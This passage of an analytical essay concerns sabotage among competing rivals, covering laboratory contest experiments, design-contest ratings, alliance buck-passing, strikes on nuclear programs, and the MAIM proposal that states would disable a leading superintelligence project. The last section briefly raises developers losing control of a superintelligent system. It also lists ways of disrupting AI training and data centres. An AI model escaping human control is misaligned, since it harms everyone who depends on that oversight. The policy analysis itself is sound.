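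Subjects' spending on sabotage fell significantly as the number of contestants rose from two to five, though less steeply than the model predicts. They bought less sabotage than predicted with two contestants and more with three, four or five, while their effort stayed close to the prediction. Stäbler concludes that sabotage is not necessarily the "small number" phenomenon that Konrad described, and that adding contestants is a poor way to control it. That conclusion seems fair for sabotage that hits everyone, since even in theory the amount each contestant suffers falls only from 49 points with two contestants to 31 with five. It's less clear that the conclusion holds for directed sabotage, where the model predicts a fall from 49 points to 7.

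Part of the excess may be spite. Subjects who destroyed more of other people's money in a separate task also bought more sabotage. In a group of five, each point of Stäbler's sabotage hurts four people at the same cost as hurting one, so a spiteful person can do more harm for the same money in a larger group. Directed sabotage does not have this advantage. Stäbler also considers whether people enjoy winning more when they beat more rivals, but that should have raised their effort too, and effort did not rise. A more mundane explanation is that subjects adjusted in the right direction but not far enough, which would produce too little sabotage with two contestants and too much with five.

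Not knowing the number of contestants made little difference. Subjects behaved roughly as if they had averaged their choices for each possible number, weighted by its probability. When each member had a 75 percent chance of competing, groups of five used less sabotage than groups of three. At 25 percent, group size had no significant effect, although the model predicts slightly more sabotage in the larger groups because a contestant in a group of three would have nobody to sabotage 56 percent of the time.

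As of March 2024, Stäbler knew of only one earlier sabotage experiment that varied a known number of rivals, by Harbring and Irlenbusch. Neither that experiment nor Stäbler's used directed sabotage, so neither tests whether people sabotage less because bystanders would share the gain.

### Three contestants who choose their victims

In *Sabotage in Asymmetric Contests* (Harbring, Irlenbusch and colleagues, 2004), subjects could choose which rivals to sabotage. Ninety students in Bonn played in fixed groups of three for 30 rounds. In each round, they decided separately for each rival whether to make that rival's effort more expensive. After seeing everyone's costs, they chose how much effort to make in a lottery contest. The winner received 1,500 Talers and the others 500 each, with 1,200 Talers worth one euro. Each act of sabotage cost 5 Talers.

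Some groups had three equally able members, while others mixed favourites with underdogs, whose effort cost 40 percent more. Another 90 students played the same game, but victims learned who had sabotaged them. The table shows how often contestants used each opportunity for sabotage.

| Group | Saboteur and victim | Saboteur hidden | Saboteur revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three equals | Any contestant against another | 48% | 54% |
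| Two favourites, one underdog | Favourite against favourite | 61% | 42% |
| | Favourite against underdog | 55% | 36% |
| | Underdog against favourite | 50% | 43% |
| One favourite, two underdogs | Underdog against favourite | 74% | 56% |
| | Underdog against underdog | 67% | 42% |
| | Favourite against underdog | 50% | 61% |

Bystanders gained from sabotage in this experiment, but that gave nobody a good reason to abstain. In the model, a first act of sabotage among three equals gains the saboteur about 30 Talers before its cost, and the bystander about the same. Sabotage cost 5 Talers, so the saboteur's own gain made it worth paying for. The model therefore predicts that everyone will always sabotage everyone, but the subjects did so only about half the time. Perhaps they had scruples, or hoped for a truce, since three equals who all stopped would each save 10 Talers in each of their 30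 rounds together.

Charging players 20 Talers for each act of sabotage would test the dispersion effect. In the same model, an act that raises one rival's costs by a fifth gains the saboteur about 30 Talers in a group of three and about 13 in a group of five, so at that price sabotage would be profitable only in the smaller group.

The evidence that contestants single out the leader is more direct, though not especially strong. When saboteurs were hidden, a lone favourite suffered 74 percent of the possible attacks, compared with 58 percent for each underdog. This difference was statistically significant, but it arose partly because the favourite sabotaged others less often. Underdogs attacked the favourite somewhat more than they attacked each other, but not significantly so. When there were two favourites, they attacked each other a little more than they attacked the underdog, a difference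 that was barely significant even by a lenient test.

These small preferences for attacking the favourite ran against the game's incentives. If nobody has sabotaged anyone yet, the model implies that an underdog gains about 21 Talers from attacking the favourite and 29 from attacking the other underdog, because sabotage raised costs by a percentage and so did more harm to someone whose costs were already high. Subjects may have seen the favourite as the person to beat. The experiment therefore doesn't test Münster's explanation, in which the leader is the most profitable target, but it suggests that people may attack the leader even when another target is more profitable. This evidence is tentative because there were only ten groups of each kind.

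Underdogs also attacked less often when they faced two favourites (50 percent) than when they faced one (74 percent), although the gain from attacking a favourite was only slightly smaller, at about 18 Talers instead of 21. Harbring and colleagues interpret this as resignation, in which a contestant who sees little hope of winning may give up on sabotage even when it would still be profitable.

### When victims know who did it

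Revealing the saboteurs' identities reduced sabotage in the unequal groups but not in the equal ones. Subjects were also more likely to sabotage someone who had sabotaged them in the previous round than someone who had not.

Victims still retaliated when the saboteur's identity was hidden, and not knowing sometimes made them more likely to attack both rivals. Among contestants who belonged to the more numerous type in an unequal group and had been attacked once in the previous round, favourites sabotaged both rivals 46 percent of the time when they did not know who was responsible and 21 percent when they did. For underdogs, the figures were 58 and 33 percent.

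Bystanders gain less from free-riding if victims also punish them. With three contestants, a victim who doesn't know which rival was responsible can retaliate against both for 10 Talers. In a bigger group, indiscriminate revenge would cost more and mostly harm innocent people, so bystanders would probably be safer.

When victims could identify saboteurs, each underdog attacked a lone favourite 56 percent of the time, down from 74 percent when saboteurs were anonymous. Attacks between underdogs fell even further, and the underdogs' preference for attacking the favourite became statistically significant.

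### Leaders who emerge during the contest

Harbring and colleagues' favourites started with an advantage they could not avoid. Gürtler, Münster and Nieken (2013), in *Information Policy in Tournaments with Sabotage*, find that when contestants have to earn the lead, workers who are ahead attract more sabotage because they are more dangerous rivals, and that this discourages hard work early on.

Amegashie reports that an organiser can reduce this discouragement by keeping the results of the first stage secret. Contestants who don't know who is ahead cannot single out the leader. Stäbler looked instead at secrecy about the number of rivals, and his subjects generally used about as much sabotage when they didn't know the number as when they did.

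Researchers disagree more about who commits sabotage than about who suffers it. Amegashie reports that in a study of 1,422 judo fights, less able fighters were more likely to use sabotage and tended to use it against more able ones. But a judo fighter has only one opponent and can't leave the sabotage to someone else, so the study is only weak evidence on whether a weak contestant would attack a leader when a stronger rival might do it instead.

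In Harbring and colleagues' experiment with hidden saboteurs, whichever type of contestant was in the majority attacked more, whether favourites or underdogs. In groups of two favourites and one underdog, the favourites used 58 percent of their opportunities for sabotage and the underdog used 50 percent. In groups of two underdogs and one favourite, the underdogs used 70 percent and the favourite used 50 percent. With only three contestants, it is hard to separate the effect of being weak from the effect of having another weak contestant in the group.

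### Small and large online contests

Real contests vary much more in size. An earlier draft of the study of Threadless, the T-shirt company whose designers rated one another's entries, does compare small contests with large ones. That draft, *Strategic Behavior in Contests with Ability Heterogeneous Agents* (Riedl, Grad and Lettl, 2019), reports more sabotage in larger contests, the opposite of what Konrad predicts.

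But the average designer was more lenient towards rivals when competing, and the draft's estimates imply that this was true in contests of every size. Competing made a designer about 1.2 percentage points less likely to give zero stars in the smallest contests and 0.4 points less likely in the largest. The difference could mean either that sabotage increased with contest size or that designers were less generous to rivals in larger contests.

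This result also doesn't match the draft's own model particularly well. Suppose ten strong designers all sabotage one another. If an eleventh joins them, there will be twenty more acts of sabotage, ten by the newcomer and ten against the newcomer. The total goes up, but each designer is no more likely than before to attack any particular strong rival. The ratings data measure this likelihood rather than the total. Threadless contests also grew considerably in their early years, so changes in the community over time may account for some of the difference between small and large contests. In the 2024 version, Riedl and colleagues list three predictions, none about contest size.

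The draft has better evidence about whom contestants target. The most skilled designers were up to 4.5 percentage points more likely to give other highly skilled designers zero stars when competing against them. This agrees with the laboratory finding that favourites prefer to attack other favourites, but here the participants were not students playing an artificial game.

This sabotage changed the winner in at most 12 percent of contests, though the exact share is unclear. Riedl and colleagues got that figure by leaving out every rating by a competitor, which also removed honest ratings and the high scores that designers gave themselves. Removing only designers' scores for their own designs changed the winner in 1.4 percent of contests.

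### Larger stakes and less neutral words

Most of the laboratory contests involved little money. The difference between winning and losing a round in Harbring and colleagues' experiment was about 83 cents, and an act of sabotage cost less than half a cent. Larger prizes probably lead to more sabotage. *Sabotage in Tournaments*, a later experiment by Harbring and Irlenbusch, found more effort and more sabotage when the gap between the winner's and losers' pay was larger.

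Design contests at Threadless produced a similar result outside the laboratory. When the company doubled its prize from $500 to $1,000 in 2005, competing designers became 2.2 percentage points more likely, relative to designers who were not competing, to give a rival zero stars. Even then, competitors were still slightly less likely than non-competitors to give zero stars. Threadless announced the change on the day it took effect, so designers could not have held back entries for the bigger prize.

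Neutrally worded instructions may exaggerate how willing people are to sabotage each other. Harbring and colleagues asked subjects to choose "a cost level for the other player", and Stäbler called sabotage "Option B". *Sabotage in Tournaments* reports that people do less of it when the instructions call it "sabotage", and someone who breaks into a rival's computer presumably knows that it is sabotage. Stäbler did try to make the damage real by giving money to charity according to the group's total performance, which sabotage reduced.

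The subjects were also students deciding alone, while a company or a government usually needs several people to agree. A group may restrain a spiteful member, but it may also weaken the scruples that held back some of the students in Bonn. Neither experiment gives much reason to expect either effect to be stronger.

Retaliation is the hardest thing to reproduce in a laboratory. Outside it, a victim can sue, or wait for years and then ruin the saboteur. A victim in Bonn could raise the saboteur's costs in the next round or spend more on effort, and the session ended within two hours. Stäbler tried to prevent retaliation by showing the other players' choices anonymously and in random order.

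## States against a common threat: alliances, buck-passing and strikes on nuclear programs

A state that resists a stronger one risks far more than a laboratory subject does, since the stronger state may retaliate for decades and no court can stop it. States that stay out of the fight still benefit if the resistance succeeds. Political scientists have studied this free-riding most in alliances against leading powers. Attacks on nuclear programs are a second set of cases, in which one state's bombing often served the interests of several others.

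### Leaving the fighting to others

Resisting a leading state is called balancing. Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007), in *The Balance of Power in World History*, count an action as balancing only if it aims to check a potential hegemon, a state that could come to control the others' foreign policy. A state can balance by building up its own forces or by joining an alliance. Building an army is more like effort than sabotage, because it mainly protects the state that pays for it. A war to weaken the potential hegemon is closer to directed sabotage, and every state the hegemon threatens shares the benefit.

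Buck-passing means leaving others to bear the burden of resistance. In *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks*, Christensen and Snyder (1990) argued that European powers followed their allies straight into war in 1914 but passed the buck in the 1930s because governments had changed their minds about whether attackers or defenders had the advantage. In 1914 most governments expected attackers to win quickly, so a state that let an ally fall could be next within weeks. By the 1930s, trench warfare in the First World War had convinced Britain and France that defenders could hold out for years, so each could hope that Germany would exhaust itself against somebody else. But Germany defeated France in six weeks in 1940.

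In the volunteer's dilemma, waiting is attractive because somebody else may act. Christensen and Snyder add that the appeal of waiting depends on how much time the players think they have.

Geography helps determine which states wait for others to act. Kaufman and colleagues point out that a potential hegemon's neighbours are its most likely victims and can fight from their own defences. Distant states would have to transport their armies, and they can usually rely on the neighbours to fight for survival. Very weak states tend to hide or to bandwagon (side with the potential hegemon). States of middling strength often cooperate with the hegemon while encouraging others to resist it.

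Bandwagoning has no counterpart in the contest models, where the winner keeps the whole prize. A potential hegemon can offer an opponent territory or a favourable treaty, and a small offer can be enough. Suppose resistance would cost state B $7 billion and be worth $8 billion each to B and state C, and C is too weak to act alone. B would gain only $1 billion by resisting, so an offer worth slightly more than that would keep B out of the war, and C would lose $8 billion.

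States may also disagree about which of them is the threat. Kaufman and colleagues note that when a new power challenges an old hegemon, restraining the hegemon may help the challenger. Carol had the same worry in the three-way duel, because if she hit Ann, she would still have to face Bob.

### Why the largest ally pays the most

Members of an alliance still have to divide its cost. In *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, Olson and Zeckhauser (1966) treated the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) as a group that produces a public good, the deterrence of a common enemy. They predicted that larger members would pay more relative to their size than smaller members.

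A simple example shows why. Suppose two allies have incomes of 100 and 95, and either one, if it were alone, would spend a tenth of its income on defence. In an alliance, each also benefits from whatever the other spends, and treats that spending as if it were extra income. Each therefore wants total defence spending to equal a tenth of its own income and the other's defence spending combined. If *d*₁ and *d*₂ are what the richer and the poorer ally spend, this means that

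*d*₁ + *d*₂ = 0.1(100 + *d*₂) and *d*₁ + *d*₂ = 0.1(95 + *d*₁).

In the solution, the richer ally spends 7.6 on defence and the poorer one 2.6. The richer ally spends nearly three times as much although its income is only 5 percent larger. The poorer ally would contribute nothing if its income were 90 or less, because the richer one would already be buying as much defence as the poorer one wanted.

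Olson and Zeckhauser found that, as expected, NATO members with larger economies generally spent a larger share of their income on defence in 1964. The United States spent about 9 percent and Luxembourg less than 2. But defence budgets also pay for things that only the spender wants. Portugal, for instance, was fighting to keep its African colonies and spent a larger share than most members with bigger economies.

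Rivals trying to bring down a leader also have more reason to hold back than members of an ordinary alliance such as NATO, because they have to worry about which of them will take the leader's place. NATO's members were not competing for one prize, so when the United States deterred an attack on Europe, Luxembourg's safety did not come at American expense. The largest rival still has the most to gain, like the runner-up in the lottery contest.

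### Coalitions against land powers and sea powers

Great powers sometimes unite against the strongest of them instead of passing the buck. Levy and Thompson (2010), in *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, examined great-power alliances over the last five centuries and found that coalitions against a potential hegemon were common in Europe but much less common in the global system, where the leading states were sea powers.

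Levy and Thompson (2007) report in *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing* that great powers in Europe systematically balanced against land powers that came close to hegemony, but not against weaker leading land powers. We would expect this if war is worthwhile for the other states only when the leader threatens their independence.

The opposite happened at sea, where coalitions against the leading power became rarer and smaller as naval power became more concentrated. Great powers also allied with the leading sea power more often than against it, and in larger numbers.

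Levy and Thompson attribute the difference to what the leaders wanted. A dominant land power could conquer its neighbours, whereas sea powers were more interested in access to markets than in taking territory from other great powers. In contest terms, second place was worth much more when the winner was a sea power, because the other states could keep their land and go on trading. They therefore had less to gain from bringing the leader down.

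States preferred to ally with the leading sea power, which suggests that many of them saw it as useful protection against a more dangerous neighbour, although some may have joined it out of fear. Sea powers may also have been harder to attack, since an army needs a fleet to reach an island. That would explain why states left the leading sea power alone, but not so easily why they preferred to be its allies.

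The number of alliances against a leader is also a poor measure of how much they hurt it. Fiammenghi argues in *The Security Curve and the Structure of International Politics* that what most states do hardly matters if a few strong ones are willing to bear the burden. Many states sided with Napoleon because they feared him or hoped for territory. Austria fought him almost alone in 1809, and so did Russia in 1812, though war continued in Spain and Portugal. Yet his conquests repeatedly provoked reactions that put France itself in danger.

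These campaigns also show how free-riding can hurt those who act. Austria would have preferred to fight as part of a coalition in 1809, and it lost. The coalition that overthrew Napoleon in 1814 included Austria, Prussia, Russia and Britain, and Britain helped pay for its allies' armies. Olson's argument supports this kind of cost-sharing, which was possible because the four governments could sign treaties and watch one another's armies in the field. Sharing costs would be much harder for saboteurs who have to act in secret.

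### When the leader becomes too strong to oppose

Fiammenghi describes three stages in how a state's power affects its security. A weak state becomes safer as it gains power, because it can attract allies and deter enemies. Beyond what he calls the security threshold, more power makes it less safe, as allies leave and neutral states join its opponents. If it becomes strong enough to defeat any possible coalition, it passes an "absolute" threshold, and the other states give up and side with it.

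France was at the first stage in 1739–40, when it was extremely secure though not overwhelmingly strong, and at the second in 1807, when it was the strongest power in Europe but increasingly at risk. Macedonia and Rome reached the third stage when they faced the Greek city-states.

In the promotion tournament, each pursuer's gain from damaging the leader rises and falls in a similar way. If luck follows a Gumbel distribution and the pursuers are equal, the gain is greatest when the leader has a 50 percent chance of winning, and it is about four fifths lower when the leader's chance is 95 percent. It falls because, although the pursuers have more to regain as the leader pulls ahead, it becomes less likely that any of them will regain it.

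Fiammenghi's thresholds are much easier to find after the fact than in advance. If other states oppose a leader, it has evidently passed the first threshold, and if they submit, it has passed the second. When a government is deciding whether to resist, neither it nor the leader knows whether the leader has passed the second threshold. Fiammenghi's argument still includes a danger of buck-passing that a one-round game leaves out, which is that the leader may become too strong for all the other states combined while they wait for one another to act.

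### Empires outside modern Europe

Kaufman and colleagues think this happened often. They object that almost everything political scientists believe about balancing comes from modern Europe and the twentieth century. Their book presents eight studies of other international systems, including the Assyrian Middle East, ancient India, China's Warring States and the Mediterranean during the rise of Rome. They write that the outcome in these cases was "over and over again" hegemony rather than balance.

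Their introduction explains this with Olson's theory, which predicts that states will provide too little balancing because it is a public good. States far from the danger tend to leave resistance to those near it or seek a share of the spoils. Old local rivalries and uncertainty about the threat delay any remaining resistance. The aspiring hegemon can also divide its opponents by offering some of them rewards, and can bribe officials or set factions against one another within a state.

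A record full of empires does not prove that free-riding caused them. Threatened states may have done all they could and still lost, because the rising power could govern more territory than its rivals or turn each conquest into a larger army. Kaufman and colleagues recognise this problem, so they look at whether states tried to balance as well as who won. They also point out that states often failed to strengthen themselves by copying a rival's successful reforms, because powerful people at home stood to lose from them. That failure has little to do with what other states contributed.

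Europe may have avoided a lasting hegemony partly through luck. Kaufman and colleagues cite the historian Ludwig Dehio's argument that new powers on Europe's edges, above all Russia and the United States, repeatedly restored the balance. In the lottery contest, a new contestant weakens everyone's incentive to sabotage. But a newcomer as strong as the United States can make possible resistance that none of the existing states could have managed, so adding one very strong contestant differs from adding several weak ones.

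The two accounts conflict less than they appear to. Levy and Thompson claim only that balancing is normal in Europe and perhaps in some other continental systems. Most of the systems that Kaufman and colleagues examined were continental, so the disagreement is over whether balancing is also normal in some continental systems outside Europe. Nexon, in *The Balance of Power in the Balance*, concludes that at best a "weak" version of balance-of-power theory can survive the evidence. History therefore shows at most that trailing states can unite against a leader who threatens their survival, not that they will reliably do so in time.

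### Seven proposals for a joint strike

Stopping a state from building nuclear weapons can be quicker than defeating an army. If the program depends on one reactor, a single raid may be enough, and everyone who feared the bomb benefits. Nuclear programs are therefore a good place to look for states that volunteer to act against a common threat.

In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen occasions since 1941 when states targeted nuclear facilities in countries without nuclear weapons. Many of these attacks took place during wars that had started for other reasons. On several further occasions, a government considering a strike asked another to help or at least approve. The table lists seven such proposals, and Fuhrmann describes the last five.

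| Who proposed a strike | To whom | Target | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1963–64 | Soviet Union | China | No strike, and China tested a bomb in 1964 |
| Soviet Union, 1969 | United States | China | No strike |
| Soviet Union, 1970s | United States | South Africa | No strike |
| Israel, 1977 | Iran | Iraq | Iran struck alone in 1980 and Israel in 1981 |
| India, 1980s | Israel | Pakistan | India called off the strike |
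| Libya, after 1981 | Iraq and the Soviet Union | Israel | No joint strike |
| Israel, 2007 | United States | Syria | Israel struck alone |

None of these proposals led to joint action, though others may have stayed secret. Close allies have sometimes attacked together when already in a confrontation with the target, as the United States and Britain did in Iraq in 1998. Persuading another government to join a new attack has evidently been much harder, even when that government would have liked the program stopped.

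### China's bomb, 1963 to 1969

The prospect of a Chinese nuclear bomb worried both superpowers, India and Taiwan in the early 1960s. President Kennedy considered several ways to stop it. According to Fuhrmann, these included using tactical nuclear weapons and sending Taiwanese saboteurs into the mainland.

In July 1963 Kennedy instructed Averell Harriman, who was negotiating a nuclear test ban in Moscow, to find out whether the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev would act against China's nuclear program or accept American action. Khrushchev showed no interest. In September 1964 President Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked attack by the United States alone but still wanted to explore joint action with the Soviet Union. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, raised the subject with the Soviet ambassador, who treated a Chinese bomb as something both countries would have to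 live with. China tested a bomb three weeks later.

The roles were reversed in 1969. After Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border that year, a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react to a Soviet attack on China's nuclear facilities. The Nixon administration did not encourage the idea, and the Soviet Union did not attack.

The first episode resembles a volunteer's dilemma. Both superpowers would have gained from a strike, but whichever carried it out would have risked war with China, and the United States was unwilling to take that risk alone. Khrushchev had another reason to refuse, since helping Washington bomb a fellow communist country would have discredited him among other communists.

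By 1969 the situation was more like a three-way duel. Nixon had come to think that the destruction of China would be bad for the United States, because China tied down part of the Soviet army. Removing China's bombs would have made the Soviet Union, the stronger of America's two opponents, safer. Delay had also made a strike riskier, because China now had nuclear weapons and might retaliate with them.

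### Two attacks on the same reactor

Israel had more success in Iraq, though not through cooperation. In 1977 it approached Iran about a joint attack on Iraq's nuclear facilities, but the Iranian government was not interested. Iraq invaded Iran on 22 September 1980, and within days Iranian aircraft returning from another raid attacked the Osirak research reactor near Baghdad, causing only minor damage. The attack required almost nothing extra from Iran because it was already at war and its aircraft were already in the air.

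Israel destroyed the reactor the following June. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian, and Israel risked losing its pilots and provoking Iraq. Iran also benefited, since Iraq was trying to conquer part of its territory. The reactor, which France had supplied for peaceful purposes, was under international inspection, so many governments saw the raid as an attack on the inspection system.

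The United Nations Security Council unanimously condemned Israel for its 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor. The United States voted for the resolution and delayed a delivery of fighter aircraft to Israel. After the 1991 Gulf War, however, the US defence secretary, Dick Cheney, thanked the former commander of Israel's air force for the raid, which he said had made the American campaign against Iraq easier. The United States had contributed nothing to the raid it benefited from, and had helped to punish Israel for it.

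The size of the benefit is less certain. The raid destroyed the reactor, but Fuhrmann notes that scholars still debate how effective it was beyond that. Iraq then continued its nuclear work in secret, and in 1991 the United States missed some Iraqi facilities because it did not know they existed.

### Syria and a president who declined

In 2007 Israel discovered that Syria was building a reactor at al Kibar with North Korean help. Prime Minister Ehud Olmert asked President George W. Bush to bomb it. Bush wrote in his memoirs that the American air force could have destroyed the reactor easily, but that bombing a sovereign country without warning would cause "severe blowback".

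Israel then bombed the reactor on its own. Few leaders condemned the raid, and some observers concluded that other governments secretly welcomed it. Israel did not acknowledge the attack for more than a decade, which allowed Syria to say little about it and avoid a war. Syria bulldozed the remains, apparently to keep inspectors from learning what the building had been.

Israel, the weaker of the two beneficiaries, acted while the United States stayed out, which reversed the pattern in NATO's budgets. Israel bordered Syria and had fought it repeatedly, so the reactor threatened Israel far more than it threatened the United States. Israel also had a diplomatic advantage, because an American attack only four years after the invasion of Iraq would have alarmed many more governments than the Israeli one did.

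The United States ultimately lost nothing by Bush's refusal. The refusal could have been reasonable even if he did not know that Israel would strike alone, but a government that expects an ally to act anyway has a strong reason to decline.

### Sabotage and strikes against Iran

Iran's program was harder to stop than Iraq's or Syria's, which each had a single critical site. Fuhrmann lists six Iranian sites that an attacker would probably have had to destroy, including the uranium enrichment plants at Natanz and near Qom. Attacking a dispersed program is closer to additive supply, in which each strike adds to the result without being decisive.

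Much of the early campaign was covert. Around 2009 and 2010, the Stuxnet malware destroyed about a thousand uranium-enrichment centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant. Experts generally attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither government has formally admitted it. Assassins also killed several Iranian nuclear scientists, and explosions damaged Natanz again in 2020 and 2021. These attacks slowed the program but did not stop it, and because the attackers remained officially unknown, other governments did not have to take a public position.

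The attacks became open in June 2025. Israel bombed nuclear and military sites for more than a week before the United States joined in. American planes dropped very heavy bombs on the enrichment plant near Qom, which Iran had built inside a mountain, beyond the reach of Israel's bombs. By then Israel had destroyed much of Iran's air defence, so the American pilots ran less risk than they would have on the first day. Iranian missiles killed more than two dozen people in Israel, while Iran's retaliation against an American base in Qatar killed nobody.

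In this case the states with the most at stake acted together but did not contribute equally. Israel contributed most of the effort until the attack needed something only the United States could supply. When each state must do a necessary task that the other cannot, neither can free-ride on the other for its own part, which is closer to weakest-link supply than to the volunteer's dilemma.

Other governments benefited without taking part, and some criticised the attack. Kreps and Fuhrmann's *Attacking the Atom* cites a 2010 *Guardian* report that Saudi Arabia had urged the United States to attack Iran's program. In June 2025 Saudi Arabia condemned the Israeli strikes. The condemnation may have been sincere, since the Saudi government had restored relations with Iran in 2023 and had oil facilities within range of Iranian missiles. It may also have been partly a way to avoid retaliation. The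 German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, was unusually frank in saying that Israel was doing the dirty work for everyone.

### Which beneficiary acts

These episodes could be unrepresentative, since the best-known cases are the most dramatic. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps 2009; published in a journal in 2010) was the first large statistical analysis. It covers every case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a state that did not yet have nuclear weapons.

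They found little evidence that the prospect of retaliation or international condemnation deters attackers. States were more likely to attack or consider attacking when they believed the target might use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively in other ways. States that felt sufficiently threatened were willing to accept serious consequences.

Individual cases seem to contradict this. Bush worried about blowback in 2007, and Fuhrmann reports that India held back from bombing Pakistan's enrichment plant partly because it feared condemnation. But fear of the consequences could stop many attacks without stopping governments from considering them, since a government that plans an attack and then abandons it still counts as having seriously considered one. The risks of attacking may also have more influence on which beneficiary acts than on whether any of them does.

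The beneficiaries face very different levels of threat. According to Fuhrmann, how threatened a state feels depends mainly on whether it has a history of violent conflict with the target and whether the target is a dictatorship. Israel may have suspected Algeria of wanting a bomb, but it did not attack Algeria's nuclear facilities, partly because the two countries had never fought a major war. A threatened state also needs the means to act. A South African bomb might have threatened Zambia in the 1970s, but Zambia could hardly have destroyed the program by itself.

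The most likely attacker is therefore a state with both a bitter history with the target and a capable air force, and often only one state fits that description. This makes the threatened states a privileged group, and the likely attacker has much less reason to wait because no other state is likely to act. After the United States declined to destroy the Syrian reactor, Israel could not reasonably expect a neighbour to do it.

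### Newcomers rather than leaders

All of these targets were trying to catch up. The states that attacked them were usually stronger, and several already had nuclear weapons. A leader can normally retaliate much more effectively than Syria could in 2007, so one state's willingness to attack a newcomer is weak evidence of whether any state would attack the strongest power.

The nuclear cases also differ from a contest for a single prize, in which rivals divide what the victim loses. If Israel prevented Iraq from building a bomb, Iran benefited too, but this did not make Iran more likely to win anything Israel wanted or reduce Israel's own gain. The cases are therefore good evidence that a state will sometimes carry out sabotage that also benefits states that contributed nothing, but they do not test the dispersion effect.

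The closest case to an attack on a leader comes from the Second World War, when the Allies believed that Germany might be ahead in the race for an atomic bomb, though it was not. British commandos failed to destroy a plant in Norway that produced heavy water, which German scientists needed for a reactor. Allied bombers damaged the plant in 1943, and saboteurs sank a ferry carrying its heavy water in 1944. The Allies had agreed to fight Germany together, and because they were already at war with it, the attacks brought little risk of additional retaliation.

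The United States was the actual leader, and it alone had nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949. The Soviet Union stole American designs and built its own bomb instead of trying to destroy the American program. Britain, France and China also built their own. The proposals for preventive attack came from the American side. Fuhrmann notes that some influential Americans in the 1950s wanted to strike the Soviet Union.

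## Threatened sabotage of a leading AI project when several states trail

The Soviet Union did not attack the American nuclear program while the United States was the only country with the bomb. But in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which introduced Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that if a country approaches a similar lead in artificial intelligence, its rivals will disable the project. They expect this threat to deter countries from seeking such a lead.

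### Why rivals would interfere

The lead in question is in superintelligence, AI that surpasses people in nearly every field. As Wildeford summarises it in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, the first step of the argument is that whichever nation builds it first can use it to develop still better AI and stronger cyber weapons, and may come to dominate everyone else.

The other danger is that the developers lose control of the system, which would threaten their own country as well as its rivals. Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, raised this danger again in November 2026. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, he finds it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of something a thousand times smarter than people.

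Either danger could lead other states to interfere, by means ranging from covert interference with an AI system's training, through open cyberattacks, to physical attacks on data centres and their power supply. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, describe a similar escalation and add that the threat of sabotage alone might keep every country's AI development slow, without anyone having to carry it out.

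MAIM resembles nuclear deterrence, but it is less clear who has to act. A country that suffers a nuclear attack knows that it has to retaliate itself. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) points out that the main threat under MAIM is "preventive sabotage by rivals", which leaves open which rival will act. If several countries are behind, each can hope to free-ride on another's sabotage.

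Barnett and Scher think the arrangement is stable only if rivals can both see what a project is doing and sabotage it within its breakout time, the time it needs to advance secretly past the accepted limit. They also note that the project's security must be strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing the AI but weak enough for other governments to get in.

### Delaney's estimate

Delaney, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) think tank, breaks MAIM into three premises in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* and estimates the probability of each, given the ones before it. For simplicity, he assumes that the United States leads and that China is the only state that might sabotage the US project.

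| Premise | Delaney's probability |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States develops superintelligence | about 70% |
| China then carries out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months | about 60% |
| The United States then backs down rather than risk a world war | about 60% |

In favour of the first premise, a small lead could grow quickly once AI does most of the work of improving AI, and China will probably watch American progress closely. But even a superintelligence might fail to disable every Chinese nuclear weapon, and many influential people in China doubt that current methods will lead to superintelligence.

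The second premise is supported by the fact that little could hold the United States to its earlier promises once it was dominant. But China may fear escalation, since nuclear-armed rivals have so far avoided major direct conflict. China also has no obvious moment to act, because the United States can expand its computing capacity gradually.

Delaney thinks the American public cares much more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating China, and that China would probably accept limits on its own AI in return. But American leaders may think China is bluffing, or may move the work to underground data centres.

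Multiplying the three figures gives roughly 25 percent. They are one person's judgements, and he presents them as such. The first two matter most for the free-rider problem, because the third concerns how the leader responds after somebody has acted. Together, the first two imply a 42 percent chance that China fears domination and does something effective about it.

Suppose two trailing states fear domination and each has a 60 percent chance of attacking the leader, regardless of what the other does. The chance of at least one attack is then 84 percent, compared with 60 percent if there were only one such state. But each state may be less inclined to attack if it can wait for the other to do it. The leader is safer with two pursuers than with one only if this free-riding lowers each state's chance of attacking from 60 percent to below about 37 percent.

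Delaney writes that the same logic could apply to Russia, which may have even more reason to attack than China does because it cannot otherwise compete in AI. That seems to contradict the lottery contest, in which the runner-up had the most to gain from damaging the leader.

### Two countries or many?

Other critics of MAIM also tend to write about two countries. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), a commentary from the research organisation RAND, treats the proposal as a vision of how the United States and China could compete securely. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* is about what happens if one of them thinks the other is about to succeed, and recommends mutual restraint instead of threats.

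Barnett and Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) ask how countries in general could build up the ability to sabotage one another in a coordinated way. They list this as an open research question and don't offer an answer.

A recent formal model has two states as well. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask when a leader and a laggard would each choose to pause work on superintelligence. A state that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe that harms both. Let *C* be the cost of this catastrophe as a multiple of the value of winning safely. If the loser gets nothing and the leader pauses, the laggard will pause too only if

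*C* ≥ *P*(1 − *e*^(−*B*))/0.15 − 1,

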